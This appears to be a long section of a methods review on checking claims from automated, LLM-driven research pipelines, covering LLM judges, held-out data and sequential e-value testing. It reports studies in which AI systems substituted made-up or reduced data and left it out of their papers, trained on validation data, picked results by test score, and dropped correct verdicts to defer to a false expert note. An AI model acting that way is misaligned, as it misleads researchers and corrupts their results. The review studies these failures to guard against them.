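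The stronger judge helped, but it kept only somewhat more of the good edits than of the bad ones. At the same approval rates, 28% of approved claims in the earlier example would be true, compared with 20% of claims before review. The judge's reasons were often sensible. For example, it accepted a redesigned banner as a way to make signing up easier, but signups fell by 23 because the page had become larger.

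The judge could not determine how strongly the simulator penalised large pages. When Park and Choi switched to a task whose five requirements were visible in the files, such as having exactly three signup steps, the same judge made no mistakes. Similarly, a reviewer of design rules can check whether a rule matches the table behind it, but can't determine from the text whether adding X will lower the gap in a new compound.

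Each method was tested on only 18 edits, so the percentages are rough. The judge kept about four of ten unhelpful edits and rejected about three of eight helpful ones. Measurement scores perfectly on the table's two middle columns by definition, because the simulator also supplies the correct answers. Park and Choi changed their main measure after registering it. They had planned to count accepted edits with exactly zero effect, but that rate would have been zero for all three methods. They instead counted accepted edits with zero or negative effect, which makes sense because accepting a harmful edit is worse than accepting a useless one.

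A measured improvement can be misleading if the metric leaves out something important. One edit removed email verification. The judge rejected it because it would let in unverified signups, but the simulator scored it as an improvement of seven. A real business might well have rejected it too.

Outside checks of this kind seem to be rare in published systems. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 working research systems, mostly for computer science, and found nine that ran in a closed loop. Seven of the nine only re-ran their steps mechanically, and the developers of an eighth claimed validation but showed no external check. Only CAMEO, a materials system that predates LLM agents, had an externally validated check. ChemNavigator's quantum chemistry program provides an outside check, but the system still issued the amine and cyano rules.

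### Judges that defer to an earlier verdict

A reviewer may not act on the evidence even when it can inspect it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked four models to judge whether another agent had completed its task. The models had the full record of the agent's work and tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. Automatic tests determined the correct verdict. The researchers recorded each model's verdict, then repeated the evaluation with a note saying that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict.

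When given a false note, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset, and every judge reversed some on every dataset. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the agent because the expert had failed it.

Three language models classified the reversed verdicts, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was also among the four judges tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had investigated properly and stated the right conclusion before switching to the expert's in 67% of its reversals, and Claude Opus 4.7 had done so in 75%. The two smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped investigating early. The Claude judges changed their verdicts slightly more often when they investigated for longer, but this may be because harder tasks take longer.

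A note stating that an error was present influenced Sonnet far more than one asking it to check for an error, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

Brown and colleagues then added a line telling Sonnet to reach its own conclusion because earlier reviews might be unreliable. With this line, the note overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%, and corrected 12% of wrong ones, down from 30%. The drop in corrections is a smaller loss than it looks, because the note always contradicted the judge and so was right whenever the judge was wrong. Brown and colleagues attribute only about a third of the corrections to better investigation.

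A pipeline can avoid most of this problem by withholding the first agent's verdict and confidence label until the reviewer has recorded its own. The reviewer still has to know which claim to check, but asking it "Does X lower the band gap?" is safer than telling it "The analysis agent has confirmed with high confidence that X lowers the band gap".

### EO-Agents: separate roles and different judges

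EO-Agents, the system that Ghazanfari and colleagues built, keeps its agents apart in this way. It proposes research ideas that combine two of NASA's Earth observation datasets, such as soil moisture and vegetation. A conventional machine-learning model suggests 200 new pairs, and three agents take over from there:

1. A filter scores each pair for plausibility and novelty, before any hypothesis exists.
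2. A generator writes a hypothesis for each of the 40 best pairs without seeing the scores.
3. A judge rates each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for importance, tractability (how feasible it is to test) and novelty.

The judge assesses each hypothesis twice, once "blind" with only the hypothesis text and once "contextual" with descriptions of the two datasets added. Ghazanfari and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every combination of roles, which produced 160 hypotheses and 640 judgments.

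The choice of judge explained 25.1% of the variation in importance scores, while the choice of filter and generator together explained 0.34%. GPT-5.2 rated importance about 0.6 points higher than Claude in nearly every combination, whichever model had written the hypothesis, so there was no sign of strong self-preference. However, a fixed cut-off would have very different effects with different judges. When the two models acted as filters, for example, GPT-5.2 rated 49 of the 200 pairs as both plausible and reasonably novel, compared with 18 for Claude.

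Seeing the datasets lowered the judges' average tractability score from 3.94 to 3.36. Hypotheses apparently look easier to test when the reviewer can't see what the data contain. Seeing the datasets also raised the share of hypotheses to which both judges gave the same importance score, from 37% to 63%.

Ghazanfari and colleagues give weak evidence for their conclusion that the rankings are reliable even though the scores aren't. They base it on the fact that 159 of the 160 hypotheses moved by no more than two points across the four judging conditions, but two points is half the range of the 1-to-5 scale. In the blind condition, the two judges' importance scores correlated at only 0.35. If the scores were normally distributed, the judges' top quarters would share only about 40% of their hypotheses, compared with 25% by chance. Agreement was better for novelty (0.49) and tractability (0.63),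 so a ranking on all three would be steadier than one on importance alone.

No Earth science expert checked the hypotheses. The novelty scores are a reason for caution, because both filters rated randomly chosen pairs of datasets as the most novel. They rated the supposedly unexplored pairs as slightly less novel than pairs that researchers had already used together.

### SoundnessBench: can the experiment test the hypothesis?

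Catching a bad experiment before it runs saves more time than catching a bad conclusion afterwards. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can spot bad experiments in advance, using 1,099 research proposals. Each proposal contains the hypothesis and planned experiments from a paper submitted to a major machine-learning conference, without the results. The benchmark includes only papers that the original reviewers scored clearly high or clearly low for soundness.

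Twelve models then classified the proposals. With standard instructions, they approved most proposals of both kinds. A stricter prompt told them to assume that a proposal was unsound unless the idea and design were clearly strong. The last column applies the approval rates to the earlier example, in which 20% of the claims are good:

| Judge and prompt | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Share of approvals that would be right |
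|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 24% |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | No approvals |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 37% |

The strict prompt mostly replaced one kind of error with another. It helped Claude Opus 4.6 but made GPT-5.4 useless as a filter, so a prompt that works for one model may fail completely with another.

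The original reviewers had seen the full papers, and poor results may have lowered their soundness scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. However, only one researcher assessed each proposal, and the study doesn't show how well other experts would have done on the same task.

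Models notice glaring problems. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments clearly didn't match the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A pipeline could use a model to catch a plan that measures the HOMO to test a claim about hydrogen output. The benchmark gives less reason to expect a model to notice that a plan has too few controls. All the proposals concerned machine learning, and the newest models in the study date from early 2026, so both results need checking for current models and for chemistry.

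### The case for automated review

Automated review is cheap enough to cover every summary and verdict in a pipeline as well as the final rule, whereas a human expert would probably have time for only a small sample. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81, or about four cents per answer, for two models to score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

The measured gains are largest when the text contains everything the reviewer needs. GPT-5.4 rejected nearly all the mismatched experiments, and Park and Choi's judge made no mistakes when the requirements were visible. When the answer lay outside the text, that judge still blocked 60% of the unhelpful edits, far better than the agent's self-report.

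A panel of reviewers could also help, depending on the voting rule. With three independent reviewers who each approve 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a majority vote would approve 97% of the true claims and 22% of the false ones. In the earlier example, an approved claim would then be true 53% of the time. Requiring all three to approve would raise this to 87% but reject 27% of the true claims. These figures assume the reviewers err independently, which is the reason for using models from different developers.

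Giving different instructions to copies of one model is a weaker alternative. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) describes a system in which an Advocate looks for evidence for a claim, a Skeptic looks for evidence against it, and an Arbitrator decides. All three run on the same DeepSeek model. On 40 research hypotheses, the system marked 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% for a debate between agents with identical instructions. A single critic marked 20.1%, so the three roles added little.

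The study also had no answer key, so it couldn't show whether marking more claims as contested meant being right more often. Among claims labelled as supported, 21.7% had poor evidence with the panel and 25.9% with the single critic, a difference well within chance (p = 0.61). Eze didn't test panels of different models, but cites a report that an earlier system, ReConcile, did better on reasoning problems with a mix of models. It isn't yet known whether a mixed panel would also reject more false design rules.

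Giving reviewers different evidence may be more useful than giving them different personalities. One reviewer could receive the raw table without the summary, another could receive the molecules that contradict the rule, and a third could run the comparison within each ring size. Their errors should overlap less because they aren't all relying on the same summary.

### Two papers reviewed by the original authors

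Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, compared automated reviews with reviews by people who knew the research question unusually well. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one per agent. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

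Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the programming and run hundreds of experiments, but they had dropped their best ideas after small, weak tests. The second agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Reviewer Viet Nguyen called this "a huge leap". Drawing a universal rule from a handful of compounds is the same kind of overinterpretation.

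The automated reviews had identified much of this. A copy of the model that saw only the finished paper reviewed the drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Its last review of the second paper made almost the same objection as Nguyen, that six hand-designed statistics can't rule out every alternative. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of running a better experiment. Both agents also relied too much on the most lenient of three outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

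A pipeline could give its reviewer the power to stop it. For example, if the reviewer finds that ring size might explain a result, the pipeline would have to run a comparison stratified by ring size before issuing a rule based on that result, rather than just adding that "ring size may play a role."

The study covers only two papers. The human reviewers knew that agents had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the automated reviewers' accuracy remains unknown, because a reviewer that rejects every paper would have been right about both. Measuring their accuracy would require giving the same reviewers good papers too.

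## Testing hypotheses and rules on held-out data

Data not used to propose a rule can contradict it, even when a reviewer might approve the rule because it sounds right. The easiest way to get such data is to set some aside at the start.

### The procedure

1. Ordinary code splits the dataset before any agent sees the data or a summary of them. One part goes into a file that the agents can't open.
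2. The agents explore the other part as freely as they like.
3. When they have a claim worth testing, the pipeline freezes it. It records the feature, the property, the direction and minimum size of the effect, the molecules the claim covers, the statistical test and the pass mark.
4. Code runs that test once on the held-out part and stores the result, whether the claim passes or fails.

A frozen claim might read: "Among aromatic molecules with up to three rings, those with group X have a lower mean band gap. The claim passes if Welch's t-test gives p < 0.05 and the difference is at least 0.1 eV." If the claim fails, the agents can revise it, but the revised claim must be tested on new held-out data.

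Researchers call this kind of advance commitment *preregistration*. Researchers using the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) specify the outcome, the test and the decision rule, such as a significance threshold or minimum effect size. They also document their pilot tests, because trying another prompt takes almost no effort and the final prompt may have given the expected pattern by chance. For the same reason, a pipeline's developers shouldn't adjust its prompts while watching the held-out results.

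### 130 features with no effect

Suppose a dataset has 400 molecules and 130 independent features, none of which affects the band gap. Each feature is present in half the molecules. After an even split, every comparison in the exploration half has about 100 molecules with the feature and 100 without it.

At p < 0.05, an average of 6.5 features pass in the exploration half. Each of these has a 2.5% chance of reaching p < 0.05 again in the same direction on the held-out half, so the average number of false rules falls to

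$$130 \times 0.05 \times 0.025 \approx 0.16$$

About one run in seven would still end with at least one false rule. Without the second test, nearly every run would.

The held-out half also corrects inflated effect sizes. With groups of 100, the standard error of Cohen's d is about 0.14. Even if all 130 features are useless, the largest |d| in the exploration half is typically near 0.4, with a p-value of about 0.005, but that feature's expected d on the held-out half is zero. A real effect of d = 0.3 that passes the first test is also inflated, to about 0.4 on average, so the exploration half can't distinguish it from the largest chance effect among 130 useless features. The rule should therefore quote the effect size from the held-out half.

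The data must be split before they are summarized. If an agent reads a summary of all 400 molecules and picks the feature with the largest difference, that feature's |d| will typically be about 0.28. A random half of those molecules will show about the same difference, because the difference was calculated partly from them. The feature would pass a "held-out" test at p < 0.05 about half the time, compared with 2.5% if the data had been split first.

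### The cost in statistical power

Splitting the data makes real effects harder to find. In the same dataset, suppose one more feature has a true effect of d = 0.3:

| Method | False rules on average | Chance of finding the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 on all 400 molecules | 6.5 | 85% |
| p < 0.05 on both halves, same direction | 0.16 | 32% |
| Bonferroni threshold on all 400 molecules | 0.05 | 29% |
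| p < 0.05, then p < 0.015 on the held-out half | 0.05 | 22% |

At the same rate of false rules, the Bonferroni correction finds the real effect more often than the split does (29% against 22%), because it uses all the data. If an agent runs a fixed list of 130 tests, correcting for them is better than splitting the data.

However, agents rarely work from a fixed list. They try a different cut-off, drop some outliers or look at a subgroup, and each choice depends on what they have just seen. A held-out test doesn't need to know how many analyses came before it, only how many frozen claims it has to judge. (E-values, which the next section covers, are another option when tests arrive one at a time.)

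Small datasets may not have enough rows to split. Detecting an effect of d = 0.3 four times out of five takes about 175 held-out molecules in each group, and d = 0.8 takes about 25. Testing a rule about a rare feature therefore requires new molecules. ChemNavigator's amine rule, for example, rested on five molecules, so a split would have left two or three on each side.

*Cross-validation* makes better use of limited data by dividing it into several parts and holding out each in turn. The agents would have to repeat the whole exploration for each held-out part, with no memory of earlier rounds, and they might propose a different rule each time. Cross-validation therefore measures how well the pipeline finds rules, but it doesn't test any particular rule.

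### Splits by family, time and laboratory

A random split protects against chance findings only if the rows are independent. When closely related molecules fall on both sides, the held-out half partly repeats the exploration half, and the test overstates how well the rule works.

The earlier example of 200 molecules in 20 batches of ten shows by how much. There, the within-batch correlation is ρ = 0.3, ten whole batches have group X, and X has no effect. Suppose the batches with X happen to have lower gaps, and a random split puts five molecules from each batch on either side. The share of the chance difference that reappears in the held-out half is, on average,

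$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/5} = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.14} \approx 0.68$$

If the exploration half shows a difference of 0.3 eV, the held-out half will show about 0.2 eV. If the split keeps each batch whole, the expected held-out difference is zero.

The best way to split the data depends on where people will use the rule. If chemists will apply it to new families of compounds, the held-out data should be whole families that the agents haven't seen. If the rule will guide next year's work, the agents could explore the older data and test the rule on the most recent, which would show whether it still holds when the equipment or the compounds under study change. Holding out a whole laboratory tests whether the effect depends on one group's instruments or procedures. Exact duplicates are a problem for every kind of split, and they can be hard to spot if the same molecule appears under two names.

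Splits that hold out whole batches or families are harder to pass, and they leave fewer independent units. Holding out half of 20 batches gives 100 test molecules but only ten batches. A rule can also fail on a new family because its effect is real but limited to the original families. In that case, the pipeline should narrow the rule's range and test the new version on further data.

### When agents reuse the held-out data

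Running the test only once is the hardest part of the procedure to follow. If a claim fails, the obvious next step is to revise it slightly and retest it on the same data. Hardt (2015) describes this in machine-learning competitions, where teams adjust their models after seeing their scores on hidden data. The scores can keep rising while the models' true accuracy stays the same.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *The reusable holdout* (2015), showed how much reusing held-out data can inflate a test score. They simulated 20,000 cases with 10,000 attributes of pure noise, assigned each case to one of two classes at random, and split the cases in half. A simulated analyst took the 500 attributes most strongly correlated with class in the training half and kept those that also had a strong enough correlation, in the same direction, in the held-out half. The classifier built from these attributes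 scored over 63% on the held-out half, although no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. The score was inflated even though the analyst had previously used the held-out half only to check attributes.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a statistic, such as the share of molecules that a rule classifies correctly.
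2. The algorithm computes it on both halves of the data.
3. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, the algorithm returns the value from the exploration half. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out value with some random noise added. The threshold also contains noise.

With a threshold of 4 percentage points, for example, if a rule is right for 58% of the exploration half and 57% of the held-out half, the analyst receives the answer 58%. If the held-out figure is 50%, the answer might be 50.6%. Because each answer reveals very little about individual held-out cases, the analyst can't fit a rule to them. The guarantee holds for an enormous number of questions in which the two halves agree, but only for a limited number of failed checks, which grows roughly with the square of the size of the held-out set.

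This works for large datasets but not for most laboratory ones. With 50 held-out molecules, a share varies by about 7 percentage points by chance, which is more than the threshold in the example. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) suggests using methods like Thresholdout to form hypotheses on the exploration data, then confirming the hypotheses on a separate set before publication.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a companion paper, gives a simpler method that also suits small datasets. If the agents have received only k pass-or-fail answers from the held-out data, they can have reached at most 2ᵏ different claims based on those answers. A Bonferroni correction for 2ᵏ tests therefore covers the next claim, however the agents arrived at it. After three answers, the next claim needs p < 0.05/8, or about 0.006. After ten, it needs p < 0.00005, which is too strict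 for a small held-out set to be useful for testing more claims.

Agents may overfit less in practice than this worst case allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude agents built models for eight machine-learning tasks, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback from the same validation set. Scores on a separate holdout set rose along with the validation scores, with no sign of overfitting. The agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether each model had beaten the previous best.

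When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise accuracy "at all costs", however, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Some agents had trained on the validation examples. Software therefore has to block the agents' access to the held-out file, since an instruction not to use it may not be enough.

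The study's reassuring result may not apply to a small chemistry dataset, because its validation sets had at least 5,000 examples. With 5,000 examples, the researchers' formula limits the error in measured accuracy to 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 50 examples, the limits are 24 and 47 points, which are too large to be useful.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested agents that compete in data-science contests. Their system divides the labelled data into a training set, a hidden set that scores each attempt, and a second hidden set that picks the final entry. After 72 hours, the agents reached the 76th percentile of human competitors on average with this arrangement, but only the 56th when they scored their own work. Yet picking the final entry with the set that had guided the search worked nearly as well as using the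 untouched one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that lucky splits and faulty scoring code, not overfitting, had mostly misled the agents. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), however, agents steadily improved on the benchmarks that guided their search, while their gains on held-out benchmarks varied. The paper names overfitting to the feedback as a risk.

### What two automated research systems did with test data

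Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, handle data on their own. Both systems take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. The researchers invented a task so that it couldn't have been in the underlying models' training data. Each example was a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", determined whether it was accepted.

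To test whether the systems peeked at the test data, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score 80% or 70%, so a higher score would suggest peeking. They ran each system 20 times.

Neither system trained on the test data, but the trap revealed that both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with made-up data. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three such runs and 97.5% in another. Agent Laboratory replaced the data in two runs. In one, it used part of the data and scored 71%, just above the limit of 70%. In the other, it used synthetic data and scored 66%, which looked normal, so the substitution could be detected only from the code and logs. Neither of Agent Laboratory's papers mentioned the change, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted it.

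A pipeline can prevent the agent from substituting other data by having fixed code load the held-out file, run the test and record the number of rows.

Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiment to report. They took five completed experiments from a project and ranked them so that the best one had the highest training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A system that kept the test data for a final check would make the same choice both times. These are the results of 200 trials per condition:

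| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores to choose models, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them much more. The reversed scores are artificial, and a careful researcher would also be suspicious of a model that did well in validation and badly on the test. But a researcher who then picks another model because of its test score can't present that score as an independent check.

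The inflation is larger when the test set is smaller. If five methods each have a true accuracy of 70%, the best of the five will score about 70.5% on a test set of 10,000, the size used in this study, and about 77.5% on a test set of 50 molecules. A habit that does little harm in machine learning could therefore do serious harm in a pipeline with a small chemistry dataset.

Other choices also depended on factors unrelated to the research question. The task description for Agent Laboratory listed two equally good accuracy measures. When one was listed first, the system reported only that one in all 20 runs, but when the other was first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 chose 47% of its datasets from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it had access to the best previous score for each dataset, compared with 18% when it didn't. Fixing the dataset and the measure in advance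 removes both choices.

### Finding the problems from logs and code

Most readers see only the final paper. Luo and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as an auditor and measured how much more it found with access to the logs and code. For each of four problems, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem.

| Problem | Correct from paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
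| Poor choice of dataset | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data leaking into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of accuracy measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than guessing when given only the paper. This makes sense, because a paper that reports one experiment contains no evidence of the four that the system discarded.

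Access to the logs and code improved the audit, but it still made many mistakes. It found 78% of the problems and raised a false alarm for 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a problem, fewer than a quarter of the audit's warnings would be right. The researchers planted many of the leakage and accuracy-measure problems and edited the logs to match, which may have made these problems easier to find than natural ones. The study doesn't give separate results for logs and code, and it covers only two systems and one auditing model, all from 2025. A stronger model might do better with the same files, but it couldn't find a discarded experiment that the files don't record.

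### New experiments on yeast

Testing a rule on held-out data from the same source checks whether a pattern is due to chance, but not what causes it, so a rule that doesn't work can pass even if the data were split perfectly. If compounds with group X have lower band gaps only because most of them have large rings, as in the earlier example, the held-out half will show the same difference, even though adding group X doesn't lower the band gap.

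Held-out tests may also fail to separate two explanations that fit equally well. In *From Data to Theory* (2026), an agent fitted equations to materials data, and for one law, wrong or incomplete equations fitted almost as well as the correct one. More data from the same range would probably not have identified the correct equation. That would take measurements in a range where the equations predict different values.

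A new experiment can test a cause because someone makes the change that the rule recommends. ChemNavigator recalculated the same molecules more accurately, which doesn't involve making that change. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that combines database searches with laboratory experiments. The system searched about 60,000 recorded facts about baker's yeast for patterns and linked those patterns to amino acid levels in thousands of strains, each missing one gene. This gave 1,933 hypotheses of the form "cells with less arginine are more resistant to caffeine".

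At this stage, the system used cross-validation to drop any amino acid whose levels the patterns couldn't predict in left-out strains. GPT-4o agents then designed an experiment for each selected hypothesis. Robots added the nutrient and the stressful chemical to yeast and measured the yeast's growth over 20 hours. People prepared stock solutions, moved some plates and checked each plan for safety. Each experiment had a control, usually another amino acid that the model had not linked to the trait.

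The paper reports nine hypotheses. Eight had new experiments, and existing data served for the last one:

| Nutrient added | Stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Specific to the nutrient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
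| Lysine | High sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear change | No |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear change | No |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear change | No |

(The paper's own table has the signs for glutamate and formic acid the other way round, but its text and the hypothesis itself agree with the version here. The prediction failed either way.)

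Three of the nine predictions held. Resistance clearly changed in six cases, and the predicted direction was right in three of them, the average expected from guessing. Six cases are too few to conclude that the system does no better than chance, since the 95% interval for its success rate is 19% to 81%. But they do show that an association can pass a check on held-out data and still predict the wrong direction of change when someone intervenes. The original data compared strains with different genes, whereas the experiments fed extra nutrients to a single strain, and cells may respond differently to the two kinds of change.

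The experiments also tested the proposed mechanism, in which the nutrient builds up inside the cells and changes their resistance. In the three successful cases, only arginine clearly built up. Glutamate showed no clear rise, and aminoadipate fell. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that a related substance produced later in the cell's chemistry may be responsible in the glutamate case. The glutamate result could still be used to make yeast more sensitive to spermine, but the explanation isn't a reliable basis for predicting what else will work.

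Arginine reduced the growth of caffeine-treated cells more than the control, alanine, did, but part of its effect may come from adding any amino acid. Each millimole per litre of arginine reduced growth by a further 19%, which compounds to about 65% at five millimoles per litre. Alanine reduced growth by 32% at the same dose.

The aminoadipate hypothesis shows how to follow up a failed prediction. After glutamate had the opposite of the predicted effect, the system analysed the chemistry of the cells from that experiment and found that aminoadipate predicted growth in formic acid well. Testing this new idea on the same cells would have been circular, so the system ran a new experiment. Aminoadipate partly rescued the cells, by about 7% per millimole per litre (p < 0.05). However, aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast, and Brunnsåker and colleagues warn that this may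 distort the result. Two poisons can appear to weaken each other because cells that have nearly stopped growing can't slow down much further.

The last hypothesis in the table, about proline, needed no new experiment. Proline had been the control in the aminoadipate experiment, so the database already had measurements of yeast with proline and formic acid. The hypothesis came from the original database search and did not draw on these measurements, so they were still a fair test. They showed no drop in resistance, so the system could give the hypothesis a lower priority without more laboratory time.

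## Controlling false positives over a sequence of tests

The yeast system chose some of its experiments after seeing the results of earlier ones, as many pipelines do. This leads to false positives even when every experiment uses new data, because an agent that can always run one more test will eventually get a significant result by chance.

### Testing until something is significant

Suppose group X has no effect on the band gap. An agent calculates matched pairs in batches, and after each batch it tests all the pairs so far. One test at p < 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the agent stops at the first p-value below 0.05, that chance is about 14% within five batches, 19% within ten and 37% within 100. With no limit on the number of batches, a false positive is certain. The chance rises faster if the agent tests a different, unrelated feature each time, reaching 64% within 20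 tests.

Deciding when to stop based on the results is called *optional stopping*. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that ordinary p-values lose their guarantee under optional stopping because they assume a sample size fixed in advance.

The usual corrections don't work here either. Bonferroni requires the number of tests in advance, and an agent that plans to continue until something works doesn't know that number. Benjamini–Hochberg requires all the p-values before any finding can be accepted. The agent could divide up the error rate in advance, allowing 0.025 for the first test, 0.0125 for the second and so on. This is valid, but the tenth test would need p < 0.00005, and several moderately small p-values could never be combined into a finding.

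### E-values

An *e-value* is a nonnegative measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. Unlike with p-values, larger values are stronger evidence. An e-value is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null. If the null is true, the bet makes no money on average, so a large payout is a reason to doubt the null.

A simple formula converts a p-value into an e-value:

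$$e = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{p}}$$

If the null is true, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the e-value 0.5/√p averages exactly 1. Any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, which reduces the accumulated evidence against the null.

To combine several tests, the agent multiplies their e-values, as if it put all its winnings into the next bet. Here it tests each new batch separately:

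| Batch | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.58 | 3.95 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 2.89 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 25.5 |

At α = 0.05, the agent can reject the null once the product reaches 1/α = 20. The first batch gives p = 0.04, which would normally count as significant, but the agent can't stop there. It can't stop after the third batch either, when the product is 11.4. The fourth batch raises the product to 25.5, so the agent can stop. If the fourth p-value had been 0.60 instead, the product would have fallen to 7.4.

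The agent can check the product after every batch because, when the null is true, each new e-value has an expected value of at most 1. The product therefore isn't expected to grow, whatever its current value, and no stopping rule can raise its expected final value above 1. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls this result the optional stopping theorem. Suppose the agent stops as soon as the product reaches 20. If this happened in more than one in 20 runs with a true null, the average final product would be above 1, which is impossible. More generally, if the null is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α (*Ville's inequality*). This limit also holds if the agent stops for some other reason, such as running out of computing time.

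This freedom reduces statistical power. If the agent had planned exactly three tests, it could have used Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent p-values, and obtained p = 0.006 from the first three batches. The product of 11.4 is much weaker evidence, roughly equivalent to p = 1/11.4, or 0.09. A single test would need p < 0.000625 to reach 20 on its own.

### What each test may depend on

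The argument requires each e-value to be valid given everything the agent has already seen, a condition that *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) states in this form:

$$\mathbb{E}[e_i \mid \text{everything seen before test } i] \le 1$$

The agent may use the first three batches to decide what to test in the fourth, but it must choose the test before looking at the fourth batch. If it tries five independent analyses on each batch and reports only the smallest p-value, the average e-value under a true null is about 2 instead of 1, and the product of the e-values across batches tends to grow even on pure noise.

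Reusing data also breaks the condition. Suppose the agent reruns one analysis under new names and multiplies the resulting e-values. If the analysis gives p = 0.05, which converts to an e-value of 2.24, four copies give 2.24⁴ = 25. That is enough to reject the null, even though the copies add no evidence to the original result. With ten copies, the agent would reject a true null 14% of the time. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that averages of e-values remain valid, so the agent can average a fixed set of e-values from overlapping data. The average of ten copies would be the same as the e-value of one.

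Starting over causes a similar problem. An agent that resets the product to 1 after it falls to 0.3 erases its losses, and each restart adds another chance of a false positive.

### POPPER step by step

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system of LLM agents built around this method. It is named after Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, however, so a significant result counts in favour of the hypothesis being investigated.

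One of its examples is "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" (a signalling protein of the immune system). POPPER handles it as follows:

1. **Sub-hypothesis.** A design agent proposes a measurable consequence, such as a correlation between ZAP70's activity and that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues. It sees descriptions of the data tables and the p-values of earlier tests, but not the full data. It then criticises its own proposal and revises it.
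2. **Relevance check.** Another LLM call scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1. The system discards proposals below a threshold.
3. **Test.** A second agent writes and runs Python code, chooses a statistical test and returns a p-value. If the code keeps failing, the system records a failed attempt and moves on.
4. **Aggregation.** The system converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into the running product.
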